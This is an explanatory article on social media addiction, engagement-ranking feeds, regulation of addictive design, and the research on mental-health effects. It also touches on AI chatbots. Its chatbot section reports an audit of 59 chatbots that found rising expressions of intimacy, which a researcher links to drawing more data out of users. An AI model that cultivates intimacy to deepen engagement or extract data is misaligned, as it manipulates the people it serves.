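# Social media addiction, individual responsibility and harms from AI chatbots

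## What are the three answers to engagement-driven harm, and why compare social media with AI?

Social media services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X let people publish posts and videos and see what others publish. Most are free to use and earn money from advertising. Some people struggle to control their use, and researchers call it problematic when it also disrupts sleep, work, school or relationships, though they disagree about whether the worst cases amount to an addiction. Governments, courts and families have responded in three ways: leaving use to the individual, regulating the product's design, or banning some people, usually minors, from having accounts. People now disagree in the same way about AI chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, and much of the argument starts from the history of social media.

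### How a feed ranks posts, and why advertising rewards it

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to make people use it more often, for longer or more intensely. Its best-known tool is the recommendation feed, a stream of posts that software selects for each user. TikTok's "For You" feed is a good example because an employee gave the New York Times an internal description of it in 2021. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises the document and reports that the company confirmed it was authentic. According to the document, TikTok's main goal was to add daily active users, and its engineers traced daily use mainly to how long people spend in the app and whether they come back.

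To serve that goal, the software scores every candidate video for every user. Gizmodo reproduced the document's simplified equation, which in plainer notation runs:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will respond in a given way, E(playtime) is the predicted viewing time, and each V is the weight the company gives to that response. The user receives the videos with the highest scores. In a guide to feed algorithms, the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so it learns how long the user watches each one. TikTok then uses that record to make its next predictions.

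X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code, and X (2026) describes the same structure, in which each predicted action is multiplied by a weight and the results are added up. Actions such as blocking or reporting have negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of a recent version of the code by the blogger JOPR, lists the weights. A like carries 0.5, a reply 5 (rising to 20 for some posts by people with whom the user shares a mutual follow), each second of viewing 0.004 and a report −234. To take an example with invented probabilities, suppose a user follows a travel photographer who does not follow back. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like the photographer's latest pictures, a 1% chance of a reply and 20 seconds of viewing. The pictures score 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.18. For a stranger's political jibe, it predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a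 reply, 30 seconds of viewing and a 0.02% chance of a report, which gives 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.29. X then multiplies the score of a post from an account that the user does not follow by 0.75, which reduces the jibe's score to 0.22. The jibe still ranks above the pictures, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. X makes other adjustments too, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed. The heavy weight on replies need not mean that X prefers quarrels because, as JOPR notes, replies are rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a larger weight to affect the score at all.

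Advertising explains why companies choose such targets. Platforms sell their users' attention, and the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes two common ways of charging for it. Video services such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the number of people who see an advertisement, which makes longer viewing valuable. Facebook and X more often charge for an action, such as a click or a purchase, which makes active use valuable. Either way, the companies tune their feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because that is what they can sell.

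A more innocent reason is also that a company that wants to show people what they enjoy cannot easily observe enjoyment, so it measures watching and clicking instead. This often works fairly well. Bambauer (2025) argues in *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* that a feed that matches people to the right content is simply a better product, and that TikTok overtook older rivals by building one. These measures fail when people have a self-control problem, meaning that they use something more than they would choose in advance, because an hour they regret adds as much to viewing time as an hour they wanted. YouTube tries to correct for this by predicting "valued watchtime", which combines expected viewing time with an estimate of how much the user will value it.

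### The features in dispute

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 review of the field, uses "engagement" only in relation to how items are ranked. Regulators also consider other parts of the product. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against large platforms, listed four features of TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Infinite scroll keeps loading new posts, autoplay starts the next video unprompted, and push notifications alert users when the app is closed. The fourth feature, the personalised feed, supplies the content for all three. In July the Commission made the same complaint about two Meta platforms in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). American states have also objected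 to like counts, which publicly show how many people liked each post.

These features interact. In UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted*, communication researcher Drew Cingel describes how a notification wakes a teenager who cares a great deal about what friends are doing, and the teenager reads it, keeps reading, and gets stuck. The Commission's theory is that a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot". Both of its findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them.

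Time is only part of the complaint. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) discusses a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about "rabbit holes". In a rabbit hole, the feed repeatedly shows a vulnerable user material that may worsen their mental health. A teenager could suffer that harm in twenty minutes a day, so a time limit would do little about it.

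### One teenager, three answers

Take a 14-year-old who lies in bed watching short videos past midnight on a school night.

The individual-choice approach leaves teenagers and their parents to manage use of the app, and helps them with information, settings and self-imposed limits. The app might report the week's total hours or show a reminder at eleven o'clock that one tap dismisses, and a parent might turn on supervision. The rest of the product stays the same. This approach respects differences between families and doesn't burden people who have no trouble stopping, but it relies most on the person least able to act when it's time to stop. In the European Commission's view, TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss and its parental controls require time and skill from parents.

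A design rule legally requires a company to change a product's features or defaults (the settings that apply unless someone changes them) while the product stays available. Under such a rule, the 14-year-old keeps the account, but autoplay is off, the phone stays silent at night and the feed pauses at midnight. The Commission has asked TikTok to make changes of this kind by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks during the night and changing its recommender system. Design rules can also cover adults.

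A ban keeps a group of people from having accounts or access. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025, so the 14-year-old should have no account there. Enforcing a ban requires estimating or verifying users' ages, known as age assurance, which can burden adults too. A ban also removes whatever the teenager gained from the app. Cingel cites a 2024 study in which LGBTQ+ teenagers found refuge and community on social media, although those who benefited chose very carefully which accounts to follow.

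Actual policies usually combine more than one answer. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which a coalition of 51 attorneys general accused it of driving compulsive use by children and teenagers. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the main terms give users under 18 a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, and only a parent can lift either. So Instagram closes at midnight for the 14-year-old unless a parent lifts the block. The settlement therefore combines a design rule for the company with individual choice, though the parent now makes that choice and the restrictions apply unless the parent acts. Another term leaves more to the teenager, who gains the option of a feed without personalisation.

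Even a single feature can be hard to classify. The Attorney General describes a ban on showing like counts to minors, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which covers the judgment the court entered the same day, reports that Meta must hide the counts by default. Unlike a ban, a default can be reversed. The judgment gives Meta six months to make the product changes, so no one can yet measure their full effect.

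The settlement also accounts for teenagers who respond to a limit by switching apps. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join.

### Why chatbots enter the argument

An AI companion is a chatbot presented as a friend, partner or character, which people use mainly for the relationship. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a chatbot offered for many tasks, such as writing, study, coding and advice. The difference depends partly on the product and partly on how people use it. Someone who opens an assistant for help with an essay may stay to talk about a bad day, and a law that covers only products sold as companions might not apply to that conversation.

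A social media feed selects among posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes its own replies, and developers train it by rewarding answers that people prefer. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at UC Davis, sees a progression from television, where advertisers pay for passive attention, to social media, where they pay for active engagement, to chatbots, whose one-to-one exchanges feel like talking with a person. Hilbert and five students audited 59 chatbots and found a steep rise in how often they expressed intimacy, for example by "disclosing" something about themselves. In the UC Davis article, Hilbert explains the rise by saying that intimacy draws more data out of users. The audit cannot establish that companies had this motive, because it measured only the chatbots' behaviour.

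Despite these differences, people use the social media precedent because its legal arguments and proposed remedies are already available. After Meta and YouTube lost a landmark trial over social media addiction, a researcher asked in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) whether "a similar logic" should apply to generative AI. The researcher acknowledges that medicine does not formally recognise addiction to AI, but sees strong evidence that AI has addictive properties and compares it to tobacco, whose makers knew of the danger and denied it. The researcher argues that users bear some responsibility but technology companies bear the most, because the companies profit from heavy use and hold the data that would show which features cause it.

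Courts have also begun to apply reasoning from social media cases to chatbots. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court questioned whether algorithms optimised for profit deserve free-speech protection. Bambauer recounts that a federal court in Florida then drew on that opinion when it declined to consider such protection for a chatbot's output. In October 2025 California adopted SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to watch for suicidal thoughts in conversations and take steps to avoid harm. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were incapable of causing certain harms.

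Bambauer, a law professor, thinks the borrowing repeats an old mistake. Cheap novels, comic books, radio, television and video games each provoked a panic about the young, and none seems to have done the damage people predicted. Bambauer considers the evidence against social media mixed, and argues that rules against engaging design would protect today's large firms in both social media and AI, because newcomers use engaging design to win users. Bambauer allows that some future AI technology might overpower a person's judgement, but insists that endless scrolling comes nowhere near doing so.

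Tobacco and comic books are both real precedents, and they point in opposite directions. Choosing between them takes evidence about the products themselves.

### How to read the evidence

Much of that evidence is correlational. A survey may find that teenagers who spend more time on social media report lower wellbeing, but this alone doesn't show whether heavy use lowers wellbeing, unhappy teenagers turn to their phones, or something else, such as trouble at home, causes both.

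A randomised experiment can show, within limits, whether leaving a platform causes a change. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups resemble each other on average in everything except the treatment. In a deactivation experiment, they pay one group to leave a platform for a set period and compare it with a group that stays. If the groups then differ by more than chance would readily produce, that is good evidence that leaving caused the difference. The result applies to the people and period studied, and it describes what happens when a few people leave while their friends remain, which may differ from what happens when everyone leaves at once.

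Studies measure wellbeing on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose wellbeing is scored from 0 to 100, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. If the group that left the platform averages 62, the effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 54% of it, a change few people would notice in themselves.

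A two-point gain may matter more across a population. For example, a score below 30 might signal serious trouble. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains two points, the share below 30 falls from about 6.7% to 5.5%, or some 12,000 fewer people per million. But the average gain would also be two points if one person in ten gained twenty points and the rest gained nothing. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which call for different policies.

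## Is heavy social media use an addiction?

Neither of the two main psychiatric manuals contains a diagnosis of social media addiction, though people often say that those who struggle most with social media are addicted to it. Researchers disagree about how many people would qualify for such a diagnosis.

### What clinicians look for

Clinicians already diagnose addictions that involve no drug. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, defines gaming disorder as a pattern of behaviour in which the player has trouble controlling when and how long they play, puts gaming ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously impair family life, friendships, school or work, normally for at least a year. The requirements don't include hours of play, so a professional player who practises all day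 need not have the disorder. In a talk reported by Psychiatric News, the Yale psychiatrist Marc Potenza and other presenters applied the same reasoning to social media, saying that the problems it causes matter more than how often someone uses it.

The American manual, DSM-5-TR, lists fewer behavioural addictions than ICD-11. The table draws on *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions*, a 2024 review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, and on guidance from the American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM.

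| Behaviour | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Disorder due to addictive behaviours | The only behavioural addiction in the manual |
| Gaming | Disorder due to addictive behaviours | A condition that needs further study |
| Social media | No diagnosis of its own | No diagnosis |

Even specialist publications misreport whether the two diagnostic manuals list gaming as a disorder. *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a guide for psychiatrists, says that neither does, while *Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026) says that both do.

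A condition can exist before a diagnostic manual lists it. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Kuntz that some people, perhaps only a small group, may have a social media addiction much like an addiction to alcohol or tobacco. Potenza suggested that clinicians could use the existing category "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors".

Velez and colleagues describe a case that shows how a clinician might assess heavy use. Sam, aged 15, spends six to eight hours a day on social media, mostly in communities of anime fans. Over six months he has seen less of his friends, and his sleep and schoolwork have suffered. He becomes distressed when he cannot access the fan content. Velez and colleagues identify loss of control, use of social media to manage mood, and impaired functioning, and they call this problematic use. They suspect that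 Sam's anxiety and his heavy use feed each other. If so, taking away his phone would treat only part of the problem.

### How a questionnaire turns symptoms into a score

Researchers cannot interview everyone in a study of thousands of people, so they rely on questionnaires, many of which borrow criteria from older addictions. *Problematic Digital Media Use and Addiction* describes how Kimberly Young, a pioneer of internet addiction research, adapted the criteria for pathological gambling.

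The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has six items, one for each feature that the psychologist Mark Griffiths considers common to addictions:

- salience, or thinking about social media a great deal
- tolerance, or needing more of it
- mood modification, or using it to change how one feels
- relapse, or failing to cut back
- withdrawal, or distress when one cannot use it
- conflict, or harm to work, study or relationships

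According to *The association between depression and addictive social media use*, respondents answer each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), for a total of 6 to 30. Velez and colleagues give 24 as the cut-off for probable addiction, the total for someone who answers 4 to every item.

Adding up the answers gives all six symptoms equal weight, although Velez and colleagues report that salience and tolerance have weaker links to clinical problems than the other four. A teenager who answers 5 for salience and tolerance, 4 for mood modification and relapse, and 3 for withdrawal and conflict scores 24, which counts as a probable addiction. Another who answers 1 for salience and tolerance but gives the highest answer, 5, for the four symptoms with stronger links to clinical problems scores 22, which is below the cut-off.

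The cut-off also has a large effect on prevalence because many more people have middling scores than very high ones. If scores followed a bell curve with an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 24 would classify about 2% of people as addicted, a cut-off of 21 about 8%, and a cut-off of 19 about 16%. Lowering the cut-off from 24 to 19, which is less than one point per question, would multiply the number of "addicts" by about seven.

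Even a well-chosen cut-off exaggerates how common a rare condition is. If 20 of 1,000 teenagers have a true disorder, a questionnaire that correctly classifies 90% of those with the disorder and 90% of those without it would flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980. The measured rate would be nearly 12%, when the true rate is 2%. Researchers have checked the Bergen scale against structured clinical interviews, which helps, but the interviewers had no agreed criteria for the disorder.

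None of the following figures on social media addiction gives the share of people with a diagnosable disorder. Velez and colleagues cite a 2022 global meta-analysis by Meng and colleagues that put the rate of social media "addiction" at 17%. Kuntz cites a range of 5% to 20% for teenagers. According to Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*, a psychologist testified in Tennessee that social media is a challenge for 15% to 20% of his patients, but people who see a psychologist are not typical of the population.

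### Feeling addicted and having symptoms

Many people believe they are addicted to social media. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood compared this belief with people's symptoms in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, they surveyed 380 American adult Instagram users with an average age of 44. About 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction.

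Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. Chance cannot explain the gap between 2% and 18%, though a lower threshold for symptoms would narrow it. People may also use "addicted" loosely, as they do about chocolate. In *Living through the COVID-19 pandemic in Mauritius*, 91% of respondents called themselves addicted to Facebook.

Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage the addiction label. In three years of American coverage, they found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". Journalists prefer the first phrase, but the count can't show whether the coverage changed how people see themselves.

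Their experiment tested the label's effect more directly, on 824 daily Instagram users. Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly chose who would read a prompt before answering questions. The prompt used language from a US Surgeon General's warning to say that their use might be addictive. The others answered the same questions before seeing any such prompt. Those who read the prompt before answering reported less control over their use, more self-blame and a stronger desire to cut down. They also blamed Instagram more, according to Nature Asia.

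Random assignment makes it likely that the prompt caused these differences. But some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected, and because they answered soon after reading the prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling lasts or changes how much people scroll. The survey doesn't show this either. People who called themselves addicted reported more failed attempts to cut back, but those failures may have led them to adopt the label.

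The results also provide little evidence about teenagers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María calls for repeating the study with people aged 12 to 30, who use such platforms most.

### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour in children

The best-known recent evidence on children comes from *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 4,285 participants in a long-running American study of child development. The children were 10 years old on average at the start, and they completed surveys of addictive use two, three and four years later. The surveys included statements such as "I’ve tried to use my social media apps less, but I can't", quoted by Nesi and Goodwin in *Screen "addiction"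 and mental health*.

A statistical model then grouped the children by how their scores changed. For social media, 10% were in the high group, 31% in the rising group and the remaining 59% in the low group. The rising group had 2.14 times the low group's risk of suicidal behaviour, meaning suicide attempts or preparations for one (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). The high group had 2.39 times the low group's risk (1.66 to 3.43).

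The Star's *Real risk to youth mental health is ‘addictive use’, not screen time* (2025) reports that 5.1% of the whole sample showed suicidal behaviour. Combined with the group sizes and risk ratios, that rate implies absolute risks of roughly 3.4% in the low group, 7.3% in the rising group and 8.2% in the high group. These differences are serious, but even in the high group, more than nine in ten children showed no suicidal behaviour. Differences in everyday symptoms were smaller. Parents of children with rising social media scores rated problems such as aggression 1.05 points higher on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

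The study cannot show that addictive use caused any of this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use*, Amy Orben of Cambridge suggests that weak self-control might lead to both compulsive use and poor mental health. Lisa Henderson of the University of York suggests that troubled children may turn to screens, which then make their problems worse. The questionnaire probably creates some of the link too, because one of its statements is about using apps to forget one's problems, and a child with more problems has more reason to agree. According to The Star, Xiao said that a long period of addictive use came before the mental health problems, but this order is less certain than Xiao suggested, because the researchers last surveyed addictive use in the study's fourth year, the same year they measured suicidal behaviour.

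The word "addictive" also covers most of the children in the case of phones, where 49% followed a high path and 25% a rising one. Because the method places about three-quarters of children in the groups of concern, it would be a mistake to read these shares as rates of a disorder rather than as patterns among the children.

Headlines focused on another result, that total screen time at the start of the study did not predict later problems. But Nesi and Goodwin note that the children averaged only seven minutes of social media a day at age 10, compared with 70 minutes by 14. So screen time at 10 is a poor test of whether heavy social media use at 13 matters. Other analyses of the same cohort did find links between screen time and mental health. *Screen time and mental health* reports that screen time predicted later symptoms, most notably of depression and conduct problems, and *Adolescent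 screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* connects social media use with depression, especially among heavy users. Xiao's results support asking whether children can control their use as well as how many hours they spend, but they don't show that spending many hours is harmless.

### Could it be habit instead?

Anderson and Wood think that habit explains most excessive use. When someone repeats an action in the same circumstances, those circumstances begin to trigger it. A person who always opens Instagram in queues eventually takes out their phone without deciding to. *Media mastery and digital devices* points out that people can spend a long time online out of habit without being dependent. If habit is the problem, the remedies are modest. Nautilus lists turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight, logging out after each use and finding something else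 to do when bored.

Habit and addiction may also be stages of one process. *Predictors of social networking service addiction* cites research in which habitual use contributes to addiction symptoms. The psychologist Esther Rincón, also writing for Science Media Centre Spain, gives the example of scrolling in bed every night. She sees no problem in the routine itself, but is concerned if missing it one night leaves the person restless or irritable, because the habit has then become a need.

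To tell habit from addiction, researchers would have to change the cues that prompt people to use an app and see how they respond. They could, for example, silence a group's notifications and take the app off their home screens for a month. Habitual users should then open it less and hardly mind, while addicted users should go looking for it, crave it when they can't use it, and return to it despite knowing it harms them. Phone logs could record each time someone opens the app, and short questions during the day could record craving and mood. A single questionnaire is much weaker evidence, because an absent-minded scroller and a person with strong cravings may both report that they often fail to cut back.

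Distress also needs careful interpretation. Nesi and Goodwin point out that a child who gets upset at losing the phone may have been comforting a friend by text. Researchers could check whether the distress fades once the child can reach the same friends another way. Economists avoid the problem by comparing how much people use an app with how much they would choose in advance to use it. This measure works whether habit or addiction causes the gap.

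### What the label changes

According to The Star, Mitch Prinstein, chief science officer at the American Psychological Association, says a focus on addictive behaviour shifts more responsibility onto technology companies. If a product's design makes it hard to resist, telling people to use it sensibly is a weak response, and lawmakers have a reason to demand a different design.

In Anderson and Wood's experiment, though, the addiction label led participants to blame both the user and the product more. Companies also bear some responsibility if heavy use is a habit, because they chose to build notifications, which act as cues, and infinite scroll, which removes natural stopping points. The European Commission's complaint that a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot" describes habit at least as well as addiction. A regulator can object to these features without proving that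 anyone is addicted.

Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) argues that the addiction label may harm users more than the platforms do. The experiment gives this argument limited support. The prompt made people feel less in control, which may lead them to give up sooner, but it also made them want to cut down more. Only a longer trial could show which effect is stronger. Playing the problem down is also risky. Rincón reports very serious cases among children and adolescents, including failure at school and family conflict, and a family that hears "it's only a habit" may wait too long to seek help.

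### What holds without the word

The main findings hold if "problematic use" replaces "addiction". Some people, including teenagers, struggle to control their use and suffer as a result. Children who report growing difficulty controlling their use have about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour, whatever the cause, so a parent or doctor who notices that difficulty should ask what else is wrong. Heavy use alone is a poorer warning sign. Velez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which intense but unproblematic users reported more support from friends than less active users did, while problematic users were less satisfied with life and school.

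The public-health argument doesn't depend on a diagnosis either. According to The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026), researchers called in November 2026 for action on a group of behaviours that also includes online shopping and compulsive searching about illness, citing how common the behaviours are and how much harm they do.

Some claims about social media addiction are borrowed from drug addiction, such as that users need ever larger doses or can recover only by quitting completely. These claims need evidence from social media users. John Mann, a senior author on the JAMA study, recommends professional help for children with addictive use and warns that partial access can quickly reinforce an addiction. But in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, he acknowledges that nobody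 yet knows whether these children should lose all access or only some.

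## Does social media use harm people, and how much?

In deactivation experiments, adults who left Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. Researchers know much less about teenagers, the group people argue about most, because hardly anyone has run a comparable experiment with them.

### Paying adults to leave

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,844 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of them to leave, and verified that they did. Those who left spent less time online and more with family and friends, and their wellbeing was about 0.09 standard deviations higher than among those who stayed. People who had felt worse at the start gained more.

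*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. All were adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for the first week only, so both groups took a break and had some reason to expect a benefit from it. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

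Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. On the original questions, the average change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The gains were about 22% and 15% of what the average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training, achieves. The Instagram result is less certain because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and it no longer met their threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for the number of tests.

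Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. This fits the common worry that Instagram harms young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users. Heavy users did not gain measurably more than light users on either platform. This time, people who had felt worse at the start did not gain measurably more than others either.

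Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but used their phones for only 9 fewer minutes overall. Those who left Instagram replaced all of the time with other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other apps. If some of those apps do similar harm, giving up social media altogether would help more than the experiments' averages suggest.

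Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and those who depend most on a platform may have been the least willing to leave it. Several authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

### When Facebook came to college

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control create groups they can compare. They combined the dates each college gained access with a long-running survey of students' health.

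Their method compares changes in mental health between colleges. Suppose symptoms of poor mental health rise by three points at a college that has just gained Facebook and by one point at a college still waiting for it. The method treats one point as the rise that would have happened anyway and attributes the other two to Facebook. This works only if symptoms would have risen equally at both colleges without Facebook, which is open to question because Facebook reached selective colleges first.

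Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. But *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the Facebook they studied had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the size of TikTok's effect, though it is good evidence that an online social network can harm students.

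Other natural experiments use the spread of fast internet connections. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch of New York University, the most prominent academic critics of social media, review them in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026). In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after broadband arrived, especially among young people, and young women most of all. One American study found that mental health improved, which its authors attribute mainly to a stronger local economy. Broadband brings jobs, games and pornography along with social media, so the effect of social media is hard to isolate in any of these studies.

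### What the smaller trials add up to

In dozens of smaller experiments, researchers have asked people to reduce or quit social media. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 of them and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because that interval includes zero, Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that less social media would improve teenagers' mental health.

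*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people. By contrast, it found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22 in wellbeing, according to Haidt and Rausch. The participants were college students or other adults, their average age was 23, and 70% were women.

Haidt and Rausch think Ferguson's average should not combine short and long breaks from social media. They argue that people who quit for a day or two may crave it and feel irritable, while those who last longer start to benefit. In a reanalysis of Ferguson's data that they cite, breaks of under a week worsened mental health by 0.175 standard deviations and longer ones improved it by 0.156. The statistician Matthew Jané objects in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* that reanalyses of this kind divide the studies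 at an arbitrary point and rely on a dataset with incorrect effect sizes. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published by After Babel on Haidt and Rausch's side of the debate, also reports errors in Ferguson's effect sizes. If both are right about the errors, neither Ferguson's average nor the reanalysis deserves much weight.

Burnell and colleagues' estimates are still three to five times as large as the Facebook result from 2020. One reason may be that the articles they analyzed average about 170 participants each, and small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, which inflates the average effect. Another may be that participants know they are taking a break, and many will have heard that it should make them feel better. This problem affects almost every trial in the field. Meta, which stood to benefit, raised the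 same objection to its own research. Court documents show that in 2020 it found less depression, anxiety and loneliness among people who had stopped using Facebook for a week, then dismissed the result as "tainted" by media coverage.

The gap may also come from a difference in study design. Many small trials restrict all social media, while Allcott and colleagues' participants left one platform and moved to others. The true effect for young adults could therefore lie between the two sets of figures.

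The effect of cutting back may also depend on who takes part. Haidt and Rausch describe a trial with 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25, in which those limited to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better. By contrast, Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports four studies of time limits that found no benefit. Few participants in those studies kept to the limits, so the results are better evidence of what happens when people are asked to cut back than of what happens when they do.

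### The missing trials with teenagers

Governments have justified bans for under-16s partly with this research, but almost none of its participants were under 16. *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth* (Lind, Schueller and Odgers, 2026) reviewed the experiments on restricting social media. It found 40 randomised studies, none of which included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. A review for the UK government, led by Amy Orben, found no experiment that reduced social media use among healthy adolescents and measured their mental health. Orben's team rated only one of the seven earlier reviews it examined as high quality.

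The British government has since tested social media restrictions in a month-long pilot with 13- to 17-year-olds, described in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026). ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that 309 households tried a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or the removal of selected apps. Participants in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration and more time with their families. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how large any effect was, and families who knew what the restrictions were for may have looked for improvements.

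Two school trials should provide stronger evidence. *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes a trial, dated November 2025 to February 2026, that randomly assigned whole schools in England and Wales either to a waiting list or to an app that rewards pupils for cutting back on social media together. In the second trial, researchers in Bradford plan to enrol 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. An app will cap some pupils' daily use for six weeks while the others face no limit, and the researchers will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying (Bradford Research, *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*). They had not begun recruiting when they registered the study in July 2026, and planned to start that autumn (Bradford Teaching Hospitals, *The IRL Trial*, 2026).

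### Haidt, Odgers and the same evidence

Without trials, the argument about teenagers has relied on surveys. Haidt and Rausch believe social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to worsen a generation's mental health. Their best-known opponent is Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who co-wrote the review of restriction experiments. In a profile by the UCI School of Social Ecology, Odgers says that for most teenagers, particularly boys, researchers find no meaningful link between social media use and mental health problems.

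Part of the disagreement is about which average to use. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that this figure combines different kinds of outcomes, and that the same analysis found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. They also cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. The two sides' numbers can both be right. A correlation of 0.13 means that differences in use account for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² ≈ 0.017), but the heaviest users may still be at much higher risk than the lightest.

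They also disagree about what causes the link. Odgers argued in a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. A large University of Manchester study supports Odgers's doubts. It followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found that time spent on social media did not lead to later problems, according to Briefly's *Social media time does not increase teenagers' mental health problems*. Haidt and Rausch cite other studies in which more time on social media did precede later problems, including one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. They concede that distress sometimes also leads to heavier use, but say the studies Odgers cites do not show that the effect runs only that way.

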